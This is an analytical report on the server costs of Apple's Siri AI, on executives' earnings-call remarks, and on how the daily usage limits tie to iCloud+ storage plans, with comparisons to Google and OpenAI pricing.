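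- **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, in place of AFM 3 Cloud Pro: $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.
- **Gemini 2.5 Flash Image**, in place of ADM 3 Cloud: 3.9 cents per image.

The light user makes four server requests a day. For each, the model reads 2,000 tokens, including instructions and personal context, and writes 200. The heavy user makes 40 requests a day and has longer conversations, so the model reads 6,000 tokens and writes 400 each time.

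The heavy user also gives Siri AI two 10-step tasks a day. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 1,000 more with each step after that, for a total of 65,000 per task. It writes 400 tokens per step, or 4,000 per task. Each task costs about 12 cents, the same as 110 of the light user's requests.

| Cost over 30 days | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | $0.13 (120 requests) | $3.36 (1,200 requests) |
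| Images | $0.08 (2 images) | $2.34 (60 images) |
| Multi-step tasks | None | $7.28 (60 tasks) |
| **Total** | **$0.21** | **$12.98** |

The heavy user costs about 60 times as much. If Siri AI had 500 million users and 5 percent were heavy users, the total cost would be about $5.1 billion a year, with about three quarters of it coming from the heavy users. A limit that affected only them could therefore save most of the money.

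The dollar amounts could easily be several times too high or too low. List prices normally include the seller's profit, and Apple may be able to run its own chips for less, but its privacy measures add costs that an ordinary service does not have. The usage figures and the number of users are also assumptions. The example does show that a few people who use images and multi-step tasks heavily can cost more than everyone else combined.

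### Apple's spending in its 2026 accounts

Apple spends far less on data centers and equipment than the companies building the largest AI systems. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of Apple's annual report, compares Apple with Oracle, which rents out computing capacity. Oracle's capital spending in three months was $28.5 billion, more than three times Apple's for its whole fiscal year.

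The figures below come from that analysis. Apple's fiscal year ends in late September.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Research and development | $34.6 billion | $45.8 billion |
| Commitments to buy goods and services | $13.3 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Licensed intangible assets | $16.1 billion | $29.6 billion |

The capital spending in the first row covers everything from buildings to factory equipment, not just AI. It totaled $9.0 billion, about 2 percent of the $479 billion in revenue that Apple (2026) reported for the year.

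Apple's capital spending fell, but its spending on AI may not have, because renting servers counts as a running cost rather than capital spending. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for the quarter that ended in June, attributes the rise in research and development spending mainly to infrastructure, including AI, and to staff, without separating the two. Much of that infrastructure is probably for developing models rather than answering users' requests.

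The cost of answering requests appears elsewhere in the accounts. Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, said in November that Apple would record the cloud costs of Siri AI under the cost of sales for services, as quoted in Snell's *He admit it!* (2026). That category includes many other costs, so Siri AI's share will not be visible. In the nine months to June, services cost Apple $21.8 billion, or about $29 billion at an annual rate. The $5.1 billion in the illustration would add about 18 percent to that annual figure.

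Parekh also said that Apple treats Siri AI as included in the price of a device. Apple records part of that price as revenue gradually over the device's life. For example, if Apple assigned $20 of a $1,000 iPhone to Siri AI and spread it over four years, it would record $980 at the time of sale and $5 each year. Apple has not disclosed the real amount.

Apple released Siri AI on September 14, less than two weeks before its fiscal year ended on September 26, so its accounts so far show almost nothing about the cost of the release. The quarter that ends in December will be the first to include the service in full, but its results will also be hard to interpret. Apple expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, to fall from 47.9 percent to between 45 and 46 percent. Snell attributes the drop to memory prices. Parekh said that Siri AI would also affect the margin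 but did not say by how much.

Computing capacity may limit Apple as well as money. Apple warned investors in its annual report that capacity was scarce and increasingly expensive, and that it relied on outside cloud companies for some of it. Apple might be unable to get enough at an acceptable price, or at all, and might then have to restrict features or delay new ones, according to Digital Citizen's *Apple warns AI computing shortages could delay products and services*. Companies have to list such risks whether or not they expect them to happen, but the warning still supports Apple's explanation that usage limits keep the service reliable.

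### Payments to Google

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Neither company has disclosed the price, but press reports put the Gemini license at about $1 billion a year.

Apple's accounts neither confirm nor rule out that figure. Its licensed intangible assets, which are rights to use other companies' property, grew by $13.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if Apple spreads that amount over four or five years, it comes to about $3 billion a year, three times the reported price of the license. The newsletter thinks the gap may exist partly because the reported price is too low and partly because the assets include licenses unrelated to Google. In July, before the annual report gave it better figures, it had estimated the gap at five times the reported price.

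Apple's purchase commitments rose by $19.9 billion in the quarter before the January announcement, and that timing is also suggestive. But this category also includes film and television rights and deals with suppliers, and Apple doesn't name Google in its filings. Cape Fear Advisors rightly warns against treating the timing as proof.

The reported $1 billion is for the license. Apple presumably also pays Google for the servers that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but no figure appears to be public. The license may cost about the same however much people use Siri AI, but the server bill is more likely to grow with use, so it matters more for usage limits.

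### Falling prices and total spending

Running an AI model of a given quality tends to get cheaper over time, because developers find more efficient designs and chips improve. If Apple's costs fell tenfold, the heavy user in the illustration would cost the company about $1.30 a month instead of $13. Usage limits would then be much harder to justify by cost.

Apple would save that much only if it kept the quality of answers the same, which is unlikely. Its competitors keep improving their assistants, so Apple will probably spend some of the savings on running better models. At Google's 2025 prices, a request cost about four times as much on Pro as on Flash.

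Use is also likely to grow. Siri AI is not yet available on iPhones in the European Union or in China, and it works in only some of the languages Apple supports. People who find it useful may also give it longer tasks. If the number of users tripled and each used five times as many tokens, total use would rise 15-fold. Apple's bill would then rise by half even if the cost per token fell to a tenth of what it is now.

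Apple may also not benefit fully from falling costs right away. More efficient models help immediately, since the same servers can answer more requests. But Apple has committed to purchases of $5.5 billion to $6.7 billion a year through fiscal 2030. If some of that is for computing capacity at fixed prices, Apple will owe the money even if the market price falls.

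## What Tim Cook said about costs and pricing in July 2026

On July 30, 2026, Tim Cook told financial analysts that heavy users of Siri AI would be able to pay for more usage through iCloud+. He gave no prices, limits or dates, and said Apple did not yet have a complete plan. Some outlets reported this as the end of free Siri, which goes well beyond what Cook said.

### Cook's last earnings call

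Cook made the remarks on Apple's earnings call, which was his 90th and last, according to *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), which has the full transcript. According to Apple's *Company News* page, the company announced on April 20 that Cook would become executive chairman and John Ternus would succeed him as chief executive. Ternus took over on September 1, two weeks before the release of Siri AI. Cook was therefore describing a plan that Ternus would have to carry out, which may be one reason he was vague.

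Apple reported revenue of $109.4 billion for the quarter, up 16 percent from a year earlier. Services revenue, which includes iCloud+, rose 12 percent to $30.7 billion, with a gross margin of 75.6 percent. Apple expected Services growth to slow to roughly 9.5 percent in the next quarter, mainly because of exchange rates. Services revenue would grow faster if Siri AI led people to buy larger iCloud+ plans, but high server costs would reduce the margin.

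Memory was a much bigger concern on the call than AI servers. Cook called the rise in memory prices a "hundred-year flood" and said Apple had "reluctantly raised prices" because of it. Those increases were on iPads and Macs and were unrelated to Siri. Excluding a one-time benefit from tariff refunds, Apple's overall gross margin had fallen from 49.3 to 48.1 percent in three months. Parekh, the chief financial officer, said memory costs accounted for more than the entire drop.

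### The questions about Siri AI's costs

Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked what Apple had learned from the public beta of iOS 27 and whether Siri AI would help sell iPhones over the holidays. He also asked how use of the beta was affecting Apple's thinking about computing costs and about recovering some of them through iCloud+.

Cook spent most of the answer on how well testers and reviewers had received Siri AI, and didn't say whether it would sell more iPhones. On costs, he said it was early and that he did not want to claim Apple had "a complete plan". He said people who want to use Siri AI a lot would have "some kind of upgrade possibilities" and could "buy up the stack" on iCloud+, presumably by moving to a larger, more expensive plan. Apple would then see how many people did so.

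Ng brought up recovering costs, and Cook neither accepted nor rejected the idea. He came closer to it in a later answer that got less attention. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would change Apple's capital intensity, meaning how much it has to invest in things like data centers relative to its revenue. Cook replied that Apple uses both its own data centers and other companies' clouds, and that its spending on AI had already grown considerably. He said the effect of Siri AI on costs remained to be seen, but heavy users could also move up to a larger plan, and the balance between costs and upgrades was "a bit uncertain at the moment".

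Whether Apple makes money on upgrades depends on how many people upgrade and then use little of what they have paid for. The heavy user in the earlier cost illustration costs Apple about $13 a month. If that person moves to a plan that costs $7 more, Apple still loses about $6 a month on them, before the cost of the extra storage. If nine other people make the same upgrade but use only $1 worth of server time each, the ten together pay an extra $70 and cost $22. Apple could not have known in July how many light users would upgrade, when Siri AI was still in testing and nobody could buy more access.

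Cook also told Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo that being able to run some requests on the device was "very strategic" and a kind of "competitive weapon". He didn't explain why, but cost is an obvious reason.

### What Cook confirmed and what he left open

| Subject | What Cook confirmed | What Cook left open | What reporters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid use | People will be able to pay for more through iCloud+ | Prices, the start date and whether Apple would add new plans | Apple might introduce a new iCloud+ plan |
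| Free use | Nothing | How much use would be free | Siri AI would probably not stay free |
| Eligible plans | Nothing beyond "iCloud Plus" | Which plans would qualify, and how much each would include | 2TB plans would have higher limits |
| Costs | Apple is spending more on AI and uses both its own and other companies' servers | Whether paid upgrades would cover the cost of Siri AI | Paid upgrades would help offset the cost |

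PhoneArena ran the most misleading headline, which had Cook confirming that the iPhone's biggest new feature likely "won't stay free forever". The article said that PhoneArena had predicted in June that Siri would get a paywall, and that Cook had now "said it himself". But Cook didn't describe a paywall, which would keep out everyone who doesn't pay. He was talking about people who want to use Siri AI a lot, and the word "upgrade" implies that they already have something to upgrade from. PhoneArena did print Cook's words, so anyone who read past the headline could see the difference.

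Free Press Journal's *Apple May Charge For Advanced Siri & AI Features In Future* was more careful, but it overstated one part of Cook's remarks and understated another. According to its headline, Cook hinted at a new iCloud+ plan, but he did not mention one. The article then described paid access as something Apple was "actively weighing" and advised readers to treat the details as speculation. Cook had said Apple "will have" upgrade options, though it had not worked out what they would be. The outlet made one good guess, that Apple would charge for heavier use and keep a basic version free.

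Levytam (2026) listed Siri last in the headline *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans*, which fairly reflects how much of the call was about it.

### What Apple had already said in June

Apple had already said most of this when it announced the features in June. It said that some of them, including image generation, had daily limits because they relied on "powerful server models". "Increased access" would come with "most iCloud+ subscription plans", as quoted in MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27*.

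Cook's answer was less precise than Apple's June statement in most respects, but it implied that Siri AI itself would have limits, since he was answering a question about the assistant. In June, Apple's only example of a limited feature was image generation. Cook's phrase "buy up the stack" also suggested that larger plans might include more use than smaller ones, whereas Apple had said in June only that most plans would include more than the free allowance.

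Before the call, MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage Get Two New iOS 27* had described the higher limits as a perk that subscribers would get "at no additional cost". The same arrangement has also been reported as a paywall, and the two descriptions mostly reflect different users' perspectives. Someone who already pays for enough storage gets more Siri AI at no extra charge, while someone who pays for no storage has to start paying to get more.

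The word "most" was ambiguous. MacRumors first took it to mean that only the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might not qualify for the higher limits. Its later article said it was unclear whether the limits required a plan of at least 2TB, as Apple's new features for home security cameras do. Both readings are possible because iCloud+ has five plans (50GB, 200GB, 2TB, 6TB and 12TB), of which four offer at least 200GB and three offer at least 2TB.

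### Mark Gurman's comment

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman said in response to Cook's remarks that the plan "isn't new" and had been in place since the June conference. He added that 2TB plans had higher limits for both Siri AI and Apple Intelligence features. MacRumors called this revealing but noted that Apple had not confirmed it.

Gurman was right that the plan was not new. The claim about 2TB plans was also safe. "Most" of five plans means at least three, and the 2TB plan is the third largest, so Apple could exclude it only by including a smaller plan instead. The claim that the higher limits would apply to Siri AI was more informative, because Apple had not yet said so.

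Apple's later announcements supported this. In September, it listed Siri AI among the features with limits, and in November it announced higher Siri AI limits for eligible iCloud+ plans. *Siri AI usage limits will depend on your iCloud+ plan* (Chawake, 2026) reports that the largest allowance is 20 times the standard one. Gurman had not given any amounts or said whether plans smaller than 2TB would qualify.

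### How investors and analysts reacted

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Tim Cook's last quarter as Apple CEO* that Apple's shares fell after the results despite record iPhone sales. S&P Global (2026) attributed the fall to weaker expected growth, tighter supply and rising memory costs, not to Siri pricing. Fortune's report on the call, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026), led with memory prices.

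No reputable outlet appears to have reported an analyst's reaction to the iCloud+ remark itself. Of the seven analysts who asked questions on the call, only Ng and Mohan asked what Siri AI would cost Apple, which suggests limited interest in the subject. S&P Global's August summary of brokers' research also mentioned lower estimates of Apple's capital spending. Analysts apparently did not expect Siri AI to force Apple to build data centers in a hurry, though capital spending excludes rented servers.

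### What John Ternus said in the autumn

Apple provided some of the missing details before Ternus spoke about them. In September, it disclosed the usage limits in a footnote to an announcement about Apple Watch health features, where they were easy to miss. In a new support article, Apple said expanded access would be available for a fee. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) noted that Apple still had not said when the limits would begin, how high they would be or what expanded access would cost.

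On November 2, on his first earnings call as chief executive, Ternus said there would be "some usage limits" on features that rely on server models, including Siri AI and photo editing, and that anyone who needed more would be able to "purchase expanded access in the future". He said early iCloud plans had been "largely about storage", but Apple had been adding other features to them. The quotations are from *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026).

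Cook had talked about "possibilities" in July, but Ternus said explicitly that there would be limits and that people could pay to raise them. He was no more specific than Cook about the terms. Quintet pointed out that Apple had not said whether the extra access would come with every iCloud+ plan, be sold as a separate top-up or be part of a new plan. Parekh said it was too early to say much about how requests would be split between devices and servers.

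The press again treated old information as new. Almost two months after Apple published the limits on Siri AI, TechRadar's *Apple's new Siri AI isn't going to be unlimited* reported that the executives had "quietly confirmed" that it might soon have limits. TechRadar did make clear that whatever runs on the device would still be free.

Snell noted that both Ternus and Parekh had singled out iCloud+, and that in 100 countries it now included the Apple TV streaming service and the games service Apple Arcade. Snell thought it was turning from a storage plan into a general membership for Apple's online services. Services revenue had grown by almost 10 percent, the slowest rate in three years. Snell's impression, not a reported reaction, was that analysts were happy to hear that Apple had a plan to earn money from AI. In Fortune, *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera,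 2026) was less cheerful and mentioned investors' questions about Siri AI alongside the surge in memory costs.

Two weeks later, Apple named a specific software release in place of "in the future". Its support page, as quoted in Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, describes Siri AI as free with a "generous" daily limit and promises increased access with eligible iCloud+ plans from version 27.3, which was still in testing in early December. AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) took this to mean that the limits would also start then, but Apple's wording clearly ties only the increased access to that release.

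The page also settles the argument over PhoneArena's headline, since it shows that people who reach the limit can still make everyday requests, such as setting a timer, without paying. To make more complex requests, they have to upgrade or wait for the limit to reset. Viticci was not surprised that Apple had followed other AI companies in limiting cloud models, but found it a little funny that people would have to ration their use of models so much weaker than the best available.

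## How the usage limits and iCloud+ allowances work

Every device gets a free daily allowance for features that run on servers. From iOS 27.3, people who pay for at least 200GB of iCloud+ storage will get 2 to 20 times as much. Apple has published these multiples but not the size of the free allowance, so a buyer can't work out how many requests a plan covers. A leaker says the free allowance for Siri AI is 20 server calls a day.

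The paid increases had not started by early December. Apple gave testers the release candidate of iOS 27.3 on December 7, as Levytam reported in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026). A release candidate normally becomes the final version unless testers find a serious bug. AppleInsider expected the public release later in December, according to *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026).

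### Which features have limits

Apple's support page now sorts the limited features into four groups: Siri AI, image tools, server models in Shortcuts, and other companies' apps that use Apple's server models (quoted in Hackett, 2026, *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*). Apple warns that the list is not complete. Limits apply separately to each feature on each device, so making images should not reduce the Siri AI allowance, and someone with an iPhone and a Mac has a separate allowance for each feature on each device.

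Apple says the limits may vary by feature, request complexity, system demand, "system policies" and "other factors". Someone might get fewer requests on a busy evening than early in the morning, or fewer long tasks than short ones. Apple does not define "system policies".

### What changed between September and November

Apple first published the page on the day of its September event, and 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms* quoted the original wording. Apple had rewritten the page by November 16.

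| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| When limits apply | "In the future" | Apple "implements daily usage limits" |
| How long a user has to wait | Until a "time out period" ends | Until the daily limit resets |
| What still works in Siri | Not covered | Everyday requests |
| How to get more | "For a fee" | With an eligible iCloud+ plan, from version 27.3 |
| How much more | Not covered | 2 to 20 times the standard allowance |

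The features and the factors that affect the limits stayed the same. The biggest change is in how people pay. The word "fee" could have meant a separate AI subscription, but the November page mentions only iCloud+.

Apple's statements in September also conflicted on whether the limits already existed. Apple described them as future limits on its support page, but in its Apple Watch announcement it described the same features as already "subject to daily usage limits" (MacTech, 2026).

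### What happens at the limit

Siri AI notifies users who reach their limit. It pauses advanced requests but still handles everyday ones, according to Apple's examples, which Viticci quoted. Siri will still text a contact the address of a party if the user dictates the address, but it won't look up the address and tell the contact when to leave home to arrive on time. It also won't add a summary of a note to an email draft.

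The user therefore keeps roughly the old Siri and loses much of what was new in iOS 27. In *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, Velasco (2026) called this a significant downgrade for people used to more conversational answers.

The pause lasts until midnight local time, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026), so people who run out earlier in the day wait longer.

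### The clause on unreasonable use

Apple has a second, vaguer limit. In its Apple Intelligence Usage Terms, Apple reserves the right to restrict, slow down or suspend "excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent, illegal or otherwise unreasonable use". Apple decides what is unreasonable, and may consider how much and how often someone uses a feature, how complex the requests are, how busy the system is and "patterns of use".

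The clause has no exception for paying subscribers, so Apple could place extra restrictions on someone who has not used up a 20-fold allowance if it judged their use excessive. Apple probably wrote the clause mainly to stop people from reselling access or flooding its servers with requests, and most users will never notice it.

The word "automated" is unclear, though, because Apple's Shortcuts app exists to automate tasks. A shortcut that summarizes the user's calendar every morning is automated use in the ordinary sense. Apple presumably doesn't mean to ban this, since it offers its server models in Shortcuts, but the terms don't specify the limits of acceptable automation.

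Apple can also change the limits at any time and can remove a feature without notice or liability. Anyone who keeps using Apple Intelligence after the terms change accepts the new version. Subscribers therefore have no guarantee that the multiples below will last.

### What each iCloud+ plan adds

Hackett reproduced the support page's table of multiples for each plan. The monthly US prices come from Velasco, except for the 50GB plan, which costs $0.99.

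| iCloud+ plan | Monthly price | Daily allowance | Price per added standard allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | Standard | None added |
| 50GB | $0.99 | Standard | None added |
| 200GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times standard | $2.99 |
| 2TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times standard | $2.50 |
| 6TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times standard | $3.33 |
| 12TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times standard | $3.16 |

The last column shows the price divided by the number of allowances the plan adds to the free one. The 2TB plan gives five standard allowances. One is free without a plan, so the subscriber pays $9.99 for the other four, or about $2.50 each.

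On this measure, the 2TB plan is the best value and the step from 2TB to 6TB is the worst. Moving from 200GB to 2TB costs another $7 a month and adds three allowances, or $2.33 each. Moving from 2TB to 6TB costs another $20 a month and adds five, or $4 each.

These figures don't account for the value of the storage, so they apply in full only to people who don't need it. Existing subscribers get the extra use for free because plan prices are not changing.

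The words "up to" make each multiple a maximum. Apple's table applies the multiples to Siri AI and to "select" Apple Intelligence features, but it doesn't list those features.

### Families, Apple One and other countries

Each device uses its free allowance before drawing on the plan's extra allowance, according to Gizchina. When a family shares a plan, members draw on the shared extra allowance after they reach their own limits.

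The size of that extra is unclear. Suppose five people, each with one iPhone, share a 2TB plan. If every phone gets five times the standard allowance, the family has 25 standard allowances a day. If the plan adds a single pool of four allowances to the five free ones, the family has nine. Gizchina uses the word "pool", which suggests the second reading. In that case, one heavy user could use up the extra before anyone else needed it.

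Apple One, a bundle of Apple's subscriptions, includes iCloud+ storage. In June, MacRumors expected Apple One subscribers to qualify for the higher limits, but some may not. When Apple launched the bundle in 2020, its three versions came with 50GB, 200GB and 2TB. If the allowance depends on the amount of storage, the cheapest version would not raise the limits.

In some countries, paying for iCloud+ will not raise Siri AI limits. Gizchina reported that the UK is one of them, so it isn't worth buying a larger plan there just for Siri AI. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) noted that Apple gives no reason for such exclusions.

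### The leaked size of the free allowance

A leaker known as pdfu found numbers in the code of the second test version of iOS 27.3, as Gizchina reported in *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026). Each iPhone gets the following free allowances per day:

- 20 calls for Siri AI
- 10 for Image Playground and photo edits that use generative AI
- 5 for server models in Shortcuts
- 5 for other companies' apps

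The leak calls these units "tokens". Each is one call to Private Cloud Compute, not a piece of text that a language model reads or writes. A single question can need several calls. In pdfu's example, asking Siri to find a bookshop that is open now uses two, so 20 calls would cover 10 such questions.

Apple has not confirmed the numbers and could change them before the release. If the standard allowance is 20 calls a day, the multiples would give 40 a day on a 200GB plan, 100 on a 2TB plan, 200 on a 6TB plan and 400 on a 12TB plan.

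The imaginary light user in the earlier cost illustration makes four requests a day and would stay within the free allowance even if each took several calls. The heavy user makes 40 ordinary requests a day and gives Siri AI two 10-step tasks. If each request and each step takes one call, that is 60 calls a day, so the heavy user would need the 2TB plan. If the ordinary requests take two calls each, the total is 100, exactly the plan's daily limit.

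Real use may be less predictable. Gizchina reports that Mahmoud Itani, a Macworld writer with a 2TB plan, reached the limit after a handful of fairly light tasks. If a handful means five, each task would have used about 20 calls, 10 times as many as the bookshop question. Siri AI may use more calls than pdfu's example suggests, or Itani's device may not have been getting the full five-fold allowance. Either would make a plan's multiple a less reliable guide for people choosing one.

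### Whether the limits are already in force

Current versions of iOS 27 apparently have limits already, but they are much higher than the ones planned for iOS 27.3. *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) reports that free users would go from 320 requests a day to 20 per device. *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (AppleInsider, 2026) gives the drop as 93 percent. The two probably describe the same change, since going from 320 to 20 is a drop of 93.75 percent.

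A person would have to make a request every three minutes for 16 hours to reach 320 requests, which would explain why few people complained about limits in the first weeks after the release.

AppleInsider says the reduction also affects people who pay for iCloud+. The leaked numbers support this for most plans. If everyone can now make 320 calls a day, the 2TB plan's limit of 100 would be a 69 percent cut, and the 6TB plan's limit of 200 would be a 38 percent cut. Only the 12TB plan, with 400, would give more than people have now. On the smaller plans, the increased access Apple describes would be an increase only over the new free allowance.

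Neither the 320 figure nor the 20 is official, and Apple may always have meant the higher limit to be temporary. Companies often start with loose limits to see how people use a new service. Still, Apple calls the Siri AI limit "generous", which is hard to reconcile with a cut of this size.

### Shortcuts and other companies' apps

AFM Cloud Pro, the most capable server model, requires an iCloud+ plan of at least 200GB when used in Shortcuts. It is the only feature in Apple's table that is unavailable without a large enough plan. The September page listed the model without mentioning a plan, so some people may lose access when they install iOS 27.3. The ordinary AFM Cloud model remains available to everyone, within the usage limits.

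Regular Shortcuts users will probably notice the change most. In January 2026, a Mac owner wrote in the Apple Community thread *Does Apple Intelligence & Private Cloud Compute have usage amount limits?* (2026) that they used a shortcut to summarize long texts more times a day than they could count and had never reached a limit. They could use up the leaked allowance of five calls in a morning. Switching the shortcut to the on-device model would avoid the limit, but that model would probably handle long texts less well.

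Developers have a related problem because the allowance belongs to the user. An app that summarizes lecture notes might work for a student on Monday but stop on Tuesday after the fifth lecture. It is also unclear whether each app gets five calls or all of a user's apps share them. If they share, a travel app could use up the calls the lecture app needed, and the student might blame the lecture app's developer.

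Developers will therefore need a fallback for when the server allowance runs out. The app could switch to the on-device model, though that model differs between 8GB and 12GB phones, or to another company's server model, which the developer would have to pay for. For an app that people use many times a day, paying for another company's model from the start may be better, since Apple's table lists no way for a developer to buy customers a larger allowance.

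### Cameras in the Home app

In Apple's Home app, the iCloud+ plan limits how many security cameras can use AI features, such as summaries of recorded video. In September, Apple listed one camera for the 2TB plan, two for 6TB and five for 12TB.

A household with one camera needs the $9.99 plan. A second camera raises the price by $20 a month and a third by another $30, but the fourth and fifth add nothing. This is a high price for video summaries unless the household also needs the storage. The list of camera limits does not include the 200GB plan, which doubles the Siri AI allowance.

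### How Google and OpenAI charge

Google sold AI access together with storage before Apple did. In May 2025, it introduced Google AI Pro at $19.99 a month with 2TB of storage, and Google AI Ultra at $249.99 with 30TB. Google charged $9.99 for a 2TB plan without the extra AI, the same as Apple charged for 2TB, so the AI added $10 a month.

OpenAI sells AI subscriptions without bundling storage. It launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in 2023 and ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month in 2024. Both companies revise their plans often, so these launch terms indicate how each company charges but may not match what subscribers get today.

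A 2TB iCloud+ subscriber pays about half of what Google AI Pro or ChatGPT Plus cost at launch. But those subscriptions gave access to better models as well as more use, while Apple mostly sells more use of the same assistant. The main exception is the Pro model in Shortcuts. Viticci has a low opinion of Apple's models, and someone who wants the best answers would be better served by a stronger model than by five times as much use of Siri AI.

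Google has also been more open about its limits. In September 2025, it published daily prompt limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best widely available model: five for free users, 100 with AI Pro and 500 with AI Ultra. The ratios between tiers are as steep as Apple's, but buyers could see how many prompts each tier included.

### Should Apple sell AI use with storage?

In June, MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026) described iCloud+ as having a second purpose. Until then, most people had paid for it to get more storage after their phones warned them that they were running out.

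Including Siri AI allowances in iCloud+ is convenient for existing subscribers, who already have an account and a monthly bill and would have paid more for a separate AI subscription. Apple benefits too, because it can raise the value of a plan that millions of people already pay for instead of persuading them to try a new one.

Every server request costs Apple money, which is another argument for charging heavy users more. Bundling Siri usage with storage does this only roughly. A photographer with 5TB of pictures who never talks to Siri pays $29.99 a month, the same as someone with almost no files who talks to it all day. The second person is paying for 6TB of storage they barely use in order to get a higher Siri limit.

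Apple's best defense is that unused storage costs it very little, so a plan without the storage might not be much cheaper. Google charges $10 for AI on top of 2TB, which gives this some support. The objection is also minor for the 200GB plan, because few people will resent paying $2.99. It is much more serious for someone who needs 10 times the standard allowance. Apple could meet the objection by selling extra use for a single day or month.

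Gizchina considers it fair to charge for heavy use but unfair to hide the limits. Of all the objections, this is the hardest to answer and the easiest for Apple to fix. Apple has a good reason to let limits vary, since a flexible limit can be higher when the servers are quiet, while a fixed one has to be low enough for the busiest hour. But Apple could still publish a minimum, and if the leaked code is right, it already has definite numbers for each feature.

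Some buyers also feel that they have already paid for Siri AI. Gotechtor, a small technology blog, argued that most people won't care which features run on servers and will just notice that a tool has stopped working. In the most popular comment under MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print*, a reader accused Apple of squeezing customers for "every nickel and dime possible". Another reader predicted that Apple would make the free version "just annoying enough".

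This resentment goes back to the delayed launch of the new Siri. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the delay. MacRumors put the expected payment at about $25 per eligible iPhone. Apple also treats Siri AI as part of what a customer buys with a device, as Parekh's description of its accounting showed.

Apple can answer that the purchase includes Siri AI with a free allowance, and that it never promised unlimited use. It also disclosed the limits before the public release. That is a fair answer to someone who bought an iPhone 18 Pro in the autumn, but it is less persuasive to someone who bought an iPhone 16 because Apple advertised it as built for Apple Intelligence, waited two years for the new Siri, and may now get 20 calls a day.
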